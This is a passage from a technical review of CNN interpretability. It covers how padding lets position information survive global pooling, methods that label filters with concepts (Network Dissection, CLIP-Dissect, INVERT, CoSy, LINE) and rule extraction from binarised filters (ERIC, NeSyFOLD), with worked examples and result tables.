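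Ordinary test accuracy can also hide a reliance on location if the test images share the training images' biases. Kayhan and van Gemert built a task in which the class depends on whether a red block is to the left or right of a green one. In training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. A four-layer network with zero padding and global max-pooling scored 99.8% on test images with the same bias. When the two classes swapped locations in the test images, accuracy fell to 8.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The network had mostly learned to classify by vertical position, despite pooling over every position.

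### How padding lets position survive pooling

A pooled vector can still carry information about position because of *padding*, the extra cells, usually zeros, that a convolutional layer adds around its input. Padding keeps the output grid the same size as the input. Near the border, some filter placements that would detect a pattern fall outside the output grid, so a filter can detect a pattern in one part of the image and miss it in another.

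Consider a 3 by 3 filter whose only non-zero weight is a 1 in its bottom right corner. Each output cell copies the input cell diagonally below and to its right:

$$A(i,j) = X(i+1,\, j+1).$$

If a 4 by 4 input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, at (4, 4), the output has an 8 at (3, 3). If the 8 is in the top left corner, at (1, 1), it would have to appear at (0, 0), which is outside the grid, so the output is all zeros. A second filter with its 1 in the top left corner does the reverse. The maxima of the first and second filters' outputs are 8 and 0 for an 8 in the bottom right, 0 and 8 for one in the top left, and 8 and 8 for one in the middle. Pooling has removed the grid, but which filters are active still indicates where the 8 was.

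Kayhan and van Gemert showed this with a trained one-layer network, which perfectly classified whether an identical patch was at the top left or bottom right. The effect disappeared when they added enough padding for every filter weight to pass over every pixel. On the red and green blocks, a network with this *full convolution* scored 89.7% whether or not the locations had been swapped.

In deep networks, the effect extends far from the image edge because the receptive fields are large. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations when a black border kept the picture 128 pixels from the edge. In a standard 224-pixel image, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge.

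### Predicting location from the activations

A third test uses a *probe*, a small model trained to predict location from a frozen network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about location, but later layers may not use it. The probe needs a control, such as the same model trained on raw pixels, and must not add information about position through its own padding.

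Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a probe to output a map that rises steadily from left to right, regardless of the image's content. The rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps was 0.01 from raw pixels, 0.74 from VGG-16 features and 0.93 from ResNet-152 features. When the probe used features from only one block of VGG-16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block to 0.66 for the last. Adding one cell of zero padding to the probe raised the raw-pixel correlation to 0.27, so a padded probe can introduce some of the position information it is meant to detect.

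Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This is evidence that padding provides position information, although some of the drop may have come from running trained weights in an altered network. Islam, Kowal and colleagues later found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) that position information helps with some tasks and hurts with others.

A probe can also test the pooled vector directly. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) uses black canvases divided into a grid, with one small photograph from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, in one cell. It compares two networks based on ResNet-18. *GAPNet* has one filter in its last layer for each possible answer, and the mean of each filter's map is the score for that answer. *PermuteNet* also applies GAP, but then randomly shuffles the pooled values before a linear layer.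 Because the shuffle keeps changing, the linear layer cannot match its weights to particular filters, as it could if the shuffle were fixed.

The networks learned either to locate the photograph or to recognise its object. With zero padding, their accuracies were:

| Grid | Location, GAPNet | Location, PermuteNet | Object, GAPNet | Object, PermuteNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
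| 5 by 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 by 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

GAPNet's perfect scores show that averaging over positions does not necessarily remove information about location. GAPNet also scored 100% when the padding repeated or reflected values at the edge, so zero padding is not essential. Shuffling the filters reduced location accuracy by 21 to 79 percentage points and object recognition accuracy by 9 to 12. Islam and colleagues conclude that information about position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while information about objects largely does not.

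The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The number of possible locations grows with grid size, from 9 to 49, while the number of object classes stays at ten, so only the location task becomes harder in this way. On the 3 by 3 grid, where the two numbers are almost equal, PermuteNet identified locations more accurately than objects. Shuffling still reduced location accuracy more than object accuracy there, but the difference was much smaller than on the larger grids.

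GAPNet was also trained specifically to report location, so its scores show how well location can be recovered after pooling, but not whether an ordinary classifier retains it. Islam and colleagues therefore froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a linear readout followed by GAP. This readout could recover location too.

They then tested whether a network uses this position information. In a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, they ranked 2,048 channels by how much each pooled value changed when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 500 channels to zero reduced mean overlap with the correct regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero reduced it to 70.5%. Mirroring can also change a filter's response because its weights are asymmetric, but rankings that controlled for this by flipping the weights gave a similar pattern.

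These results are compatible with the earlier claim that permuting the last maps before GAP cannot change a score, because the permutation happens after the filters have responded, while padding affects whether they respond at all. The means keep everything the linear head uses, but a filter may not detect the same object equally well everywhere. If a filter labeled "dog" responds only to dogs on the left, the label is incomplete because it leaves out position.

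### How training removes spatial detail

Networks can also learn to discard position gradually, before any global pooling. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, studied this through small smooth deformations of an image. They measured the sensitivity of layer $k$ by comparing the change that a deformation $\tau$ causes with the typical difference between two images:

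$$D_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_k(\tau(x)) - f_k(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_k(x_1) - f_k(x_2)\rVert^2}.$$

They divided this by an equivalent measure for random noise, $G_k$, and found that the ratio fell with depth in trained networks.

Two mechanisms could produce this fall. *Spatial pooling* combines neighbouring positions of the same map, and a convolution can learn to do it by making a filter's weights nearly equal across its window. *Channel pooling* combines the outputs of different filters. For example, if one filter detects a pattern and another detects a rotated copy, the sum of their outputs responds to both.

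Tomasini and colleagues separated the effects of spatial and channel pooling by randomly rewiring the connections between channels in successive layers, without changing the weights within each filter. This breaks channel pooling but leaves spatial pooling intact. Rewiring would make no difference if the networks used only spatial pooling, and would stop the ratio from falling with depth if they used only channel pooling. The result was in between, so the networks were using both. The weights also became smoother during training, in layers 2 to 6 of an eleven-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 and in every layer except the first on ImageNet.

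They then designed artificial tasks to isolate spatial pooling, using images that are blank except for two active pixels. In one task, the class depends on whether the pixels are closer together than a set distance. In the other, it depends on whether they fall in the same block of a fixed grid. Exact positions are mostly irrelevant in both tasks, and the trained networks developed nearly uniform filters in their early layers.

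The second task shows why sensitivity falls. In a one-dimensional version with filters of width 2 and a stride of 2, each position in layer $k$ counts the active pixels in a block of $2^k$ pixels. Moving a pixel by one place changes the count only if the pixel crosses a block boundary, and the chance of that halves with every layer. Sensitivity to noise grows because the ReLU removes negative noise and the layers add up the positive values that remain. Experiments on simple networks matched these predictions.

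This suggests an inexpensive check on an intermediate layer that needs no images. For each 3 by 3 slice of the next layer's filters, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_9$, an analyst can calculate

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{9\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The value is 1 for uniform weights, which average the window, and 0 for weights that sum to zero, as in a typical edge detector. Values near 1 mean that the next layer depends little on arrangement within each window. Such values don't justify pooling the whole map, because a network can tolerate a shift of one pixel and still fail when the parts of an object move far apart, as Farahat and colleagues' results on sketches suggest.

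## Naming what a filter detects

To name a filter, an analyst looks for a human concept, such as "dog" or "stripes", that matches the filter's responses across many images. Some methods compare the feature map with a *segmentation mask*, which marks the image pixels that show the concept, so a good label has to match where the filter responds. Others pool each map to one number and compare the numbers with labels or descriptions of whole images, so a good label only has to match which images the filter responds to.

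The difference matters when two things tend to appear together. If the photographs with frisbees in a collection are exactly the ones with grass, image labels can't show whether a filter detects frisbees or grass, but masks can because the frisbee and the grass cover different pixels.

### Matching the feature map to a mask

The best-known mask-based method comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The method scores how well each filter outlines each of 1,197 concepts:

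1. Run every image through the network and collect the filter's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold $T_c$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions. Each position is anchored at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_c$. These form the filter's own mask, $M_c(x)$.
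5. Compare it with the mask $L_q(x)$ of each concept $q$ by *intersection over union*, summed over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{c,q} = \frac{\sum_x \lvert M_c(x)\cap L_q(x)\rvert}{\sum_x \lvert M_c(x)\cup L_q(x)\rvert}.$$

6. Give the filter the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

With a threshold of 5 and no enlargement, the filter's mask in the running example has one cell in image 1, none in image 2 and two in image 3. If a concept covers the top left cell and its right-hand neighbour in image 1, and only the top left cell in image 3, the masks share two cells and together cover four, so the IoU is 0.5. A concept at the other end of both images would score far lower, even with the same image-level labels.

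The fixed 0.5% makes the cut-off of 0.04 stricter than it looks. If the filter's mask covers a share $t$ of the pixels and the concept a share $a$, the IoU can't exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. With $t = 0.005$, a concept can pass only if it covers between about 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. A filter that responded perfectly to a colour filling a fifth of all pixels would score at most 0.025. These limits are approximate, because interpolation changes the area of the filter's mask and the sums include only images with labels in the concept's category. Even so, the score depends on the concept's size, although the method keeps the map. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of labelled filters but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

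Human raters also judged whether the labels fitted, each viewing 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. Among filters that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer of AlexNet and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of labels written by humans.

### Matching pooled activations to text or image labels

Drawing pixel masks takes a lot of human work, and a filter can only receive a label that has masks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids both problems by using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. The method needs only unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English.

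It first has CLIP compare every image with every word. It then reduces the filter's map for each image to its mean, and picks the word that best fits the images with high means. The recommended measure of fit, SoftWPMI, is

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, c) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + p_i\,(P(q \mid x_i) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log P(q).$$

Here $P(q \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $q$ for image $x_i$, and $p_i$ is the assumed probability that the image belongs among the filter's examples. The last term penalises words that suit the examples of many filters. Oikarinen and Weng set $p_i$ by rank, from 0.998 for the top image down to 0.97 for the hundredth, and 0 for the rest. An image outside the top 100 therefore adds $\log 1 = 0$. The summary affects the label by determining which 100 images count and in what order.

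Oikarinen and Weng note that any function returning one number would work, and they don't argue for the mean in particular. Their method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

The paper gives the unused spatial information as the method's main limitation, and says that it makes low-level concepts harder to detect. In early layers, the method labelled one filter "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. It also missed a filter that responds to white backgrounds. These examples used the maximum instead of the mean, to match how an earlier study had collected human descriptions, so using the maximum doesn't prevent such mistakes. CLIP still describes the whole photograph, most of which may have nothing to do with the place where the filter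 responded.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use human labels for whole images instead of CLIP. Their method, INVERT, asks how well the filter's pooled activation $s(x)$ separates the images $X_1$ that show a concept from the images $X_0$ that don't. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), or the share of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher value:

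$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X_0}\sum_{y \in X_1} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x) < s(y)\,]}{\lvert X_0\rvert\,\lvert X_1\rvert}.$$

INVERT uses the mean by default, again without an argument for it. The choice between mean and maximum can determine which label a filter gets. In the running example, suppose images 1 and 3 show a bird and images 2 and 3 show grass. "Bird" and "grass" both score 0.5 under the mean, because images 1 and 2 tie and ties count as zero in the formula. Under the maximum, "bird" scores 1 and "grass" scores 0.

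INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Compositional Explanations (2020), an earlier extension of Network Dissection, did this with masks, so "red AND striped" had to hold at the same pixels. INVERT applies the operators to image labels, which is much faster but does not check whether the concepts occur in the same place.

Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for a class. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of neurons and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. This is a poor test of mask-based labelling because a classifier's output neuron gives one number per image, not a map that can be compared with a mask. The masks were also only bounding boxes. On two segmentation networks, whose output maps INVERT pooled by taking the maximum, the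 methods were nearly level, at 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% each on the other.

### How the summary chooses a filter's images

Analysts who label filters by eye usually look at the five or ten images with the highest pooled value, so the pooling method determines which images they see. In the running example, image 3 ranks first by mean, but images 1 and 3 tie by maximum.

The mean is likely to favour textures, backgrounds and objects that fill the frame. On a 7 by 7 grid, a response at a single position must be more than 49 times as strong as a uniform response to rank above it. A filter that responds strongly to ladybirds and faintly to foliage could therefore have top images that show only leaves. ERIC, which selects images by the norm of the map, has the same tendency with the $L_1$ norm and a weaker one with $L_2$.

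Ranking images by a filter's maximum activation is likely to favour small or rare patterns, since a strong response at one position is enough for a high rank. This works for a filter that detects ladybirds, but it can mislead for one that detects grass. Any photograph with one ideal patch of grass can rank near the top, and if several of these photographs happen to show footballers, a person looking at the whole images might label the filter "football".

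These biases follow from the arithmetic, but how often they change a label in practice is unknown. The main experiments on CLIP-Dissect vary the similarity function, the word list and the images, and those on more recent methods vary the image generator or the number of search steps. None of these experiments compares the labels that the mean and the maximum give for the same filters. An analyst can compare the two with little computation by ranking the images both ways and counting how many of the top 100 appear in both lists. If the overlap is small, a label based on either list needs checking against the other.

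Human ratings don't settle the matter, because raters usually see the images the summary selected. Oikarinen and Weng showed crowd workers the ten most active images for each filter and asked whether the label fitted. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random labels. These ratings measure whether the label describes those ten images, which may not be typical. When they sampled further down the ranking, labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the labels. Colour labels fitted these lower-ranked images better than object labels did, partly because a collection contains a limited number of images of any one object.

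### Testing a label on generated images

A label should also predict how the filter responds to new images. The CoSy evaluation of Kopf and colleagues tests this by using an image generator to make, for instance, 50 pictures of what the label describes. The network processes these and a control set of ordinary photographs, and CoSy averages the filter's map for each image. It then compares the two groups by the AUC and by the difference between their mean activations, measured in standard deviations of the control group.

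As a check, Kopf and colleagues tested output neurons with known classes. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. These neurons have no feature maps to average, so the check doesn't cover the averaging step.

In a 2024 comparison on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-50, INVERT scored 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95. MILAN, which learns to caption a filter's most active image regions, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. MILAN often produced vague labels such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into test images, so its low score does not show that using image regions is a bad idea.

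For ImageNet networks, CoSy prompts for a realistic close-up of the concept, because such pictures resembled ImageNet photographs most. A close-up also makes the concept fill more of the frame, which probably raises the mean for a filter that responds all over the object. It may help a correct label less if the filter responds at one small spot. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also use the mean by default, so CoSy is unlikely to expose a bias that it shares with them.

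All the methods scored lower in the early layers of a ResNet-18. Kopf and colleagues suggest this is because simple patterns are hard to describe in words and hard to draw from a description. Another possible cause is that early maps are larger, so averaging dilutes local responses more. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Labelling methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods differ from earlier ones more in how they find candidate labels than in how they summarize feature maps. LINE, from Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for a neuron's label over ten rounds. In each round, a language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose the next concept. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".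 For about a quarter of neurons, the best label came from the language model rather than the initial list of ImageNet classes.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD, 2025), which captions crops of the most active image regions. They used CoSy and a second measure, the correlation between a neuron's activations on real images and the similarity of those images to the label, as judged by a model like CLIP. Averaging their results for the four ResNets gives:

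| Method | CoSy AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| DnD | 0.83 | 0.058 |

The AUCs suggest that labelling is nearly solved, but the correlations are low. A label can separate pictures of a concept from ordinary photographs and still explain little of how the neuron's activation varies over a whole dataset. Neither score is a settled standard. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the two CoSy measures fail some of the sanity checks in a 2025 framework for evaluating neuron explanations. CoSy scores also vary between studies. For the same layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 in the 2024 comparison and 0.87 in this one, with different random samples of neurons.

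DnD's low AUC led Zaigrajew and colleagues to question whether cropping is a viable strategy. They argue that crops are often uninterpretable and that the captioning model then describes them too broadly, as in "various perched creatures". Their own correlations don't support such a strong conclusion, because DnD is level with LINE on the ResNets and ahead of it on both of those trained to recognise scenes. All these results come from a layer that the network itself has averaged, so they can't show what pooling loses in earlier layers.

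Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address the problem of things that appear together. They give the example of a neuron that detects cartons but gets the label "cat", because many of its top images show cats in cartons. For each top image, their method finds a *contrastive* image that CLIP considers similar but that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat without a carton. It then removes what the two have in common. If $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the CLIP vectors of the two images, scaled to length 1, the adjusted vector is

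$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ changes nothing, while $\gamma = 1$ removes everything along the direction of $\phi^-$. A large $\gamma$ removes more of the cat, but also any part of "carton" that overlaps with it, so $\gamma$ is adjustable. The reported labels are more specific and more accurate than those from methods that use only active images.

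For convolutional layers, Bouanani and colleagues still use the spatial mean to choose both kinds of image, which could cause a new error. A photograph with a small carton in one corner may have a below-average mean, so the method could select it as an example without a carton and subtract part of the right answer.

### Showing the crop around the maximum

A simple improvement is to store where each maximum occurred and show the image around that position, so that the person labelling the grass filter sees grass instead of a footballer. For 50,000 images and 2,048 filters on a 7 by 7 grid, the locations take about 0.1 gigabytes at one byte each, compared with 20 gigabytes for the full maps.

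The crop has to be centred on the position's receptive field. In the usual PyTorch version of ResNet-50, the padding puts the centre for row $i$ and column $j$ of the last grid at pixel row $32(i-1)$ and pixel column $32(j-1)$, counting grid rows and columns from 1 and pixels from 0. The top left position is therefore centred on the corner of the image, 16 pixels up and 16 pixels left of the middle of its grid square.

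The size of the crop is a matter of judgement. The full receptive field is wider than the image, so a crop small enough to be useful leaves out pixels that may have contributed to the activation. One check is to blank out everything outside the crop and run the image again. If the activation at the same position stays high, the crop contains most of what activates the filter. If it drops, the filter may depend on context, although the artificial edges could also have caused the drop.

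Crops don't help when the object a filter detects is in the same place as an object that could be mistaken for it. A crop around a carton with a cat in it shows both, and you can only tell which one the filter detects by comparing it with other images. Crops also work poorly for some filters. In image 2 of the running example, eight positions tie for the maximum, so the crop shows an arbitrary part of a response that covers half the image.

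The more serious limit is that storing one location per map can hide responses when a filter detects different things in different places. Suppose the top left corner of image 3 shows a dog's face and the bottom right a car wheel, and both produce an 8. Most software returns the first location it reaches, in the top left, so the wheel never appears. The same can happen across a whole dataset. If faces usually produce an 8 and wheels a 6, the top images by maximum will all be faces, and "dog face" will look like a complete label. Sampling crops from lower in the ranking would reveal wheels in photographs without dogs. To see both responses in the same photograph, the analyst has to store more than one peak per map.

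## Building rules from filters

After naming some filters, an analyst often combines them into rules that imitate the network. A rule for road scenes might be "if there is a crowd and no grass, the scene is a street". Each condition has to be true or false for the whole image, so the analyst must reduce each filter's feature map to one number and then to a single bit. ERIC, from Townsend and colleagues, is a useful example because later systems mostly use variations of its steps.

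### How ERIC extracts rules

ERIC keeps the network up to a chosen layer and replaces everything after that layer with rules:

1. Run the training images through the network and calculate the $L_1$ norm of every feature map.
2. For each filter $c$, average the norm over the $n$ training images to get a threshold:

$$\theta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A_c(x_i)\rVert_1.$$

3. Record the filter as true for an image if its norm is above $\theta_c$, and false otherwise. This step is called *binarisation*.
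4. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these true-or-false values. Each branching point tests one filter.
5. Read each path from the root of the tree to a leaf as a rule. If the path goes through "filter 12 is true" and "filter 40 is false" to a leaf labelled "street", the rule is "12 and not 40 → street".

The tree learns from the network's predicted classes, not the correct labels, because it is meant to imitate the network. It stops branching when a branch would hold less than 1% of its parent's images. ERIC then removes conditions that make no difference. For instance, if "A and B" and "A and not B" both lead to "street", the rule becomes "A → street".

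Suppose the three images in the running example are the whole training set. Their $L_1$ norms are 8, 8 and 16, so the threshold is their mean, 32/3 ≈ 10.67. The filter is true for image 3 and false for images 1 and 2. A strong response at one position therefore counts as inactive, just like a weak response over half the image. Adding three blank images to the training set would lower the threshold to 5.33 and make the filter true for all three original images, because "true" means that the filter's total response is above its average for the training set.

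This can make a rule misleading to read. Townsend and colleagues labelled filters by looking at the ten training images with the highest norms, and one of their rules became "grass, and no tree trunks, tree tops or other trees → desert road". The rule misclassified a photograph of a forest road that contains trees. They suggest the photograph had too few trees to activate the tree filters, as one would expect when a sum over the whole map dilutes a local response. The network made the same mistake, so the rule imitated it correctly, but "no trees" still describes the photograph poorly.

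### Results on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on photographs of desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. For each of the ten ways to choose three of these classes, they trained a VGG16 network from scratch. They then extracted rules from each of the layers conv8 to conv13, with tree depths from 1 to 5. The last layer and the deepest tree gave the best validation accuracy. With those settings, the results in percent were:

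| Classes | Network, test | Rules, test | Test gap | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5 | 81.4 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0 | 81.0 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7 | 90.3 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Desert, highway, street | 86.2 | 78.7 | 7.5 | 17.1 |
| Desert, driveway, forest | 90.2 | 81.6 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 83.6 | 75.0 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
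| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1 | 78.0 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1 | 71.6 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 93.3 | 76.1 | 17.2 | 20.9 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9 | 69.6 | 21.3 | 24.5 |

The rule set for desert, forest and street is fairly compact, with 25 rules that use 33 of the layer's 512 filters. The set for driveway, forest and street is larger (33 rules and 47 filters) and much less accurate. The method was the same each time, so the size and accuracy of the rule set depend heavily on the classes being distinguished.

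The smallest gap in test accuracy between the rules and the network, 0.1 points, is misleading. The gap was 10 points on the training images, and it shrank on the test images because the network had overfitted. The network's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 81.5%, while the rules' accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 81.4%. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee high fidelity.

Accuracy and fidelity generally rose as the extraction layer moved later in the network, with a spike at conv10. Of the VGG16 layers tested, only conv10 and conv13 feed directly into a max-pooling layer, and ERIC takes their maps after that pooling. Townsend and colleagues suggest that max-pooling before thresholding may therefore help.

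The running example shows how it could. Max-pooling over 2 by 2 patches turns the three maps into

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 8&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\1&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix} 8&0\\0&8 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The $L_1$ norms are now 8, 2 and 16, so the sum now distinguishes the single peak from the diffuse response. Both are still false, because the new threshold is 8.67. The spike is only weak evidence for this explanation, because conv10 differs from its neighbours in more than the pooling. A direct test would extract rules from conv10 twice, before and after the pooling layer.

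### Why pooling can't take all the blame

The gaps in the table may come from reducing each map to one number. VGG16 flattens its last maps into a fully connected layer, and the analyst adds the $L_1$ norm to build the rules, so the network could be using positions that the rules ignore. For a 224-pixel image, VGG16's last pooling layer outputs 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values, and ERIC keeps 512 bits.

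But pooling accounts for only the first part of that reduction, from 25,088 values to 512. Thresholding then turns the 512 values into 512 bits. The two steps lose different information. In the running example, the $L_1$ norm gives images 1 and 2 the same value, so pooling merges them. The $L_2$ norm gives images 1 and 3 different values, 8 and 11.31, but both are above the average of 7.38, so thresholding merges them.

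The tree loses information too. At a depth of 5, a rule has at most six conditions, so the tree uses at most six of the 512 filters for any one image. Accuracy and fidelity both improved with deeper trees, which suggests that the limit excluded useful information, at least at the shallower depths.

Finally, ERIC replaces the layers after the chosen one, and a tree may not learn to reproduce their computation even with all the information it needs. The fully connected layers of VGG16 add up many small contributions, while a tree makes a short series of yes-or-no decisions. The earlier the extraction layer, the more of the network the rules have to replace. This could explain some of the lower accuracy at early layers, where the maps are also larger and pooling discards more.

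When Townsend and colleagues extracted separate rules for several layers and chained them, accuracy fell with each added layer. They attribute this to information lost as they binarised more filters, but each added layer also brought more pooling and another set of trees. Isolating the effect of pooling would require changing the summary while keeping the other steps fixed. They did this only informally, reporting that the $L_1$ norm gave higher fidelity than the $L_2$ norm in preliminary experiments, but both are pooled summaries.

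### NeSyFOLD and training for sparse filters

Three later papers keep the basic design and still reduce each feature map to one number: Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), *Elite BackProp*; Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), *NeSyFOLD*; and Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. They differ in which number they use, where they set the threshold and whether they retrain the network first.

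| Method | Number per filter | Threshold | Trains for sparsity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | $L_1$ norm | Mean | No |
| Elite BackProp | Mean | Mean + standard deviation | Yes |
| NeSyFOLD | $L_2$ norm | 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation | Optional |
| 2025 sparsity loss | $L_2$ norm | Adjustable mix of mean and standard deviation | Yes |

These choices can change the truth values. With the running example as the training set, NeSyFOLD's threshold is 6.87, so the filter is true for images 1 and 3. ERIC and Elite BackProp make it true only for image 3. Switching from ERIC to NeSyFOLD could therefore produce different rules from the same network, even though the filter still detects the same thing.

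NeSyFOLD also replaces the decision tree with FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns general rules with exceptions. An example is "the image shows a bathroom if the bathtub filter is true and the bed filter is false, unless exception 1 applies", where further rules define exception 1. This makes the rule sets much smaller. For desert, forest and street, NeSyFOLD's rules contain 26 conditions in total, compared with 127 for ERIC.

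The evidence that NeSyFOLD is also more accurate is weaker. Its rules scored 92% on desert, forest and street, against ERIC's 90%, and 79% on desert, driveway and highway, against 75%. But Padalkar and colleagues started with a network that was pretrained on ImageNet and more accurate than ERIC's. NeSyFOLD's rules scored about 4 percentage points below its own network on the first task and about 10 below on the second, while ERIC's rules scored 4.4 and 8.6 points below its network.

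The reported average fidelities, 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, aren't directly comparable either. ERIC's average leaves out these two tasks, on which NeSyFOLD did well, because the ERIC papers don't give fidelity for them. On the five tasks with fidelity figures for both systems, NeSyFOLD averages 73%.

NeSyFOLD uses the full feature map only to name the filters. For each filter, it finds the ten images with the highest norms, uses the enlarged feature map to select part of each image, and checks which labelled objects lie there. A filter that responds where bathtubs are can thus get the name "bathtub". But when the rule runs on a new image, "bathtub" is true whenever the norm is high enough, wherever the filter responds. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a variant, NeSyFOLD-G, that first groups filters by the cosine similarity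 of their feature maps, which depends on position. Two maps with a single peak each have a similarity of 1 if the peaks coincide and 0 if they don't.

Elite BackProp keeps the spatial mean but changes how the network is trained. During training, it ranks the filters for each class by their accumulated mean activation and treats the top $K$ as that class's "elite". It then penalizes any other filter that responds to an image of the class. The penalty acts on the same spatial mean that the rules later use, so training should make the class easier to identify from that mean.

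Kasioumis and colleagues compared rules from networks trained with and without the penalty, using the same summary, threshold and type of tree. With the penalty, fidelity on images of forest roads, highways and streets rose from 82.35% to 89.87%, and the number of filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12. On images of six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.68% to 72.69%. So a pooled, binarised summary can produce much better rules if the network is trained to suit it.

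Elite BackProp mainly shortened the rules when combined with NeSyFOLD. Over seven tasks, the average number of conditions fell from 120 to 36, and average accuracy rose from 75% to 78%. Most of the accuracy gain came from one task, recognising 43 kinds of traffic sign, where accuracy rose from 75% to 85% but varied widely between runs. On the other six tasks, the average gain was under 1 point.

The 2025 sparsity loss goes further by training for binarisation directly. It converts each norm into a value between 0 and 1,

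$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_2 - \theta_c)}},$$

and pushes this value towards 1 if filter $c$ belongs to the image's class and towards 0 otherwise. With NeSyFOLD's threshold of 6.87, the three images in the running example have values of 0.76, 0.02 and 0.99. Extraction then rounds these to 1, 0 and 1, which is the same as asking whether the norm is above the threshold. The binarisation step itself hasn't changed, but training has moved the norms away from the threshold, so rounding should lose less.

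Padalkar and colleagues report that their method is 9% more accurate on average than NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, produces rule sets 53% smaller, and comes within 3% of the original network's accuracy. They identify binarisation after training as the root cause of the earlier accuracy loss. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish it, because the new loss function also trains the network to express the class through the norm, which could reduce the accuracy lost to pooling as well as to thresholding.

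Sparsity training limits what the rules can explain. The target for a filter depends only on the image's class, so a filter assigned to "bathroom" should respond to every bathroom, including those without a bathtub. If training succeeds completely, the filter detects the class rather than an object in it, and a rule such as "bathtub → bathroom" explains very little. The rules also describe the retrained network, so they may not apply to a network already in use.

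Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, extended the approach to transformers. They train a set of sparse concept activations, binarise them and pass them to FOLD-SE-M. The published article reports accuracy 5.14% better than the standard transformer's. That is a good result for a classifier, but to be more accurate, the rules must disagree with the standard transformer on some images. The article presents them as a decision layer of the new model, which is a better description than "surrogate".

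Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, review rules built from filters as a way to turn a network's internal representations into executable logic. They also explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is a problem for rules that treat each filter as one concept. For example, if a filter detects both dog faces and car wheels, the norm adds the two responses together.

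### Rules over individual positions

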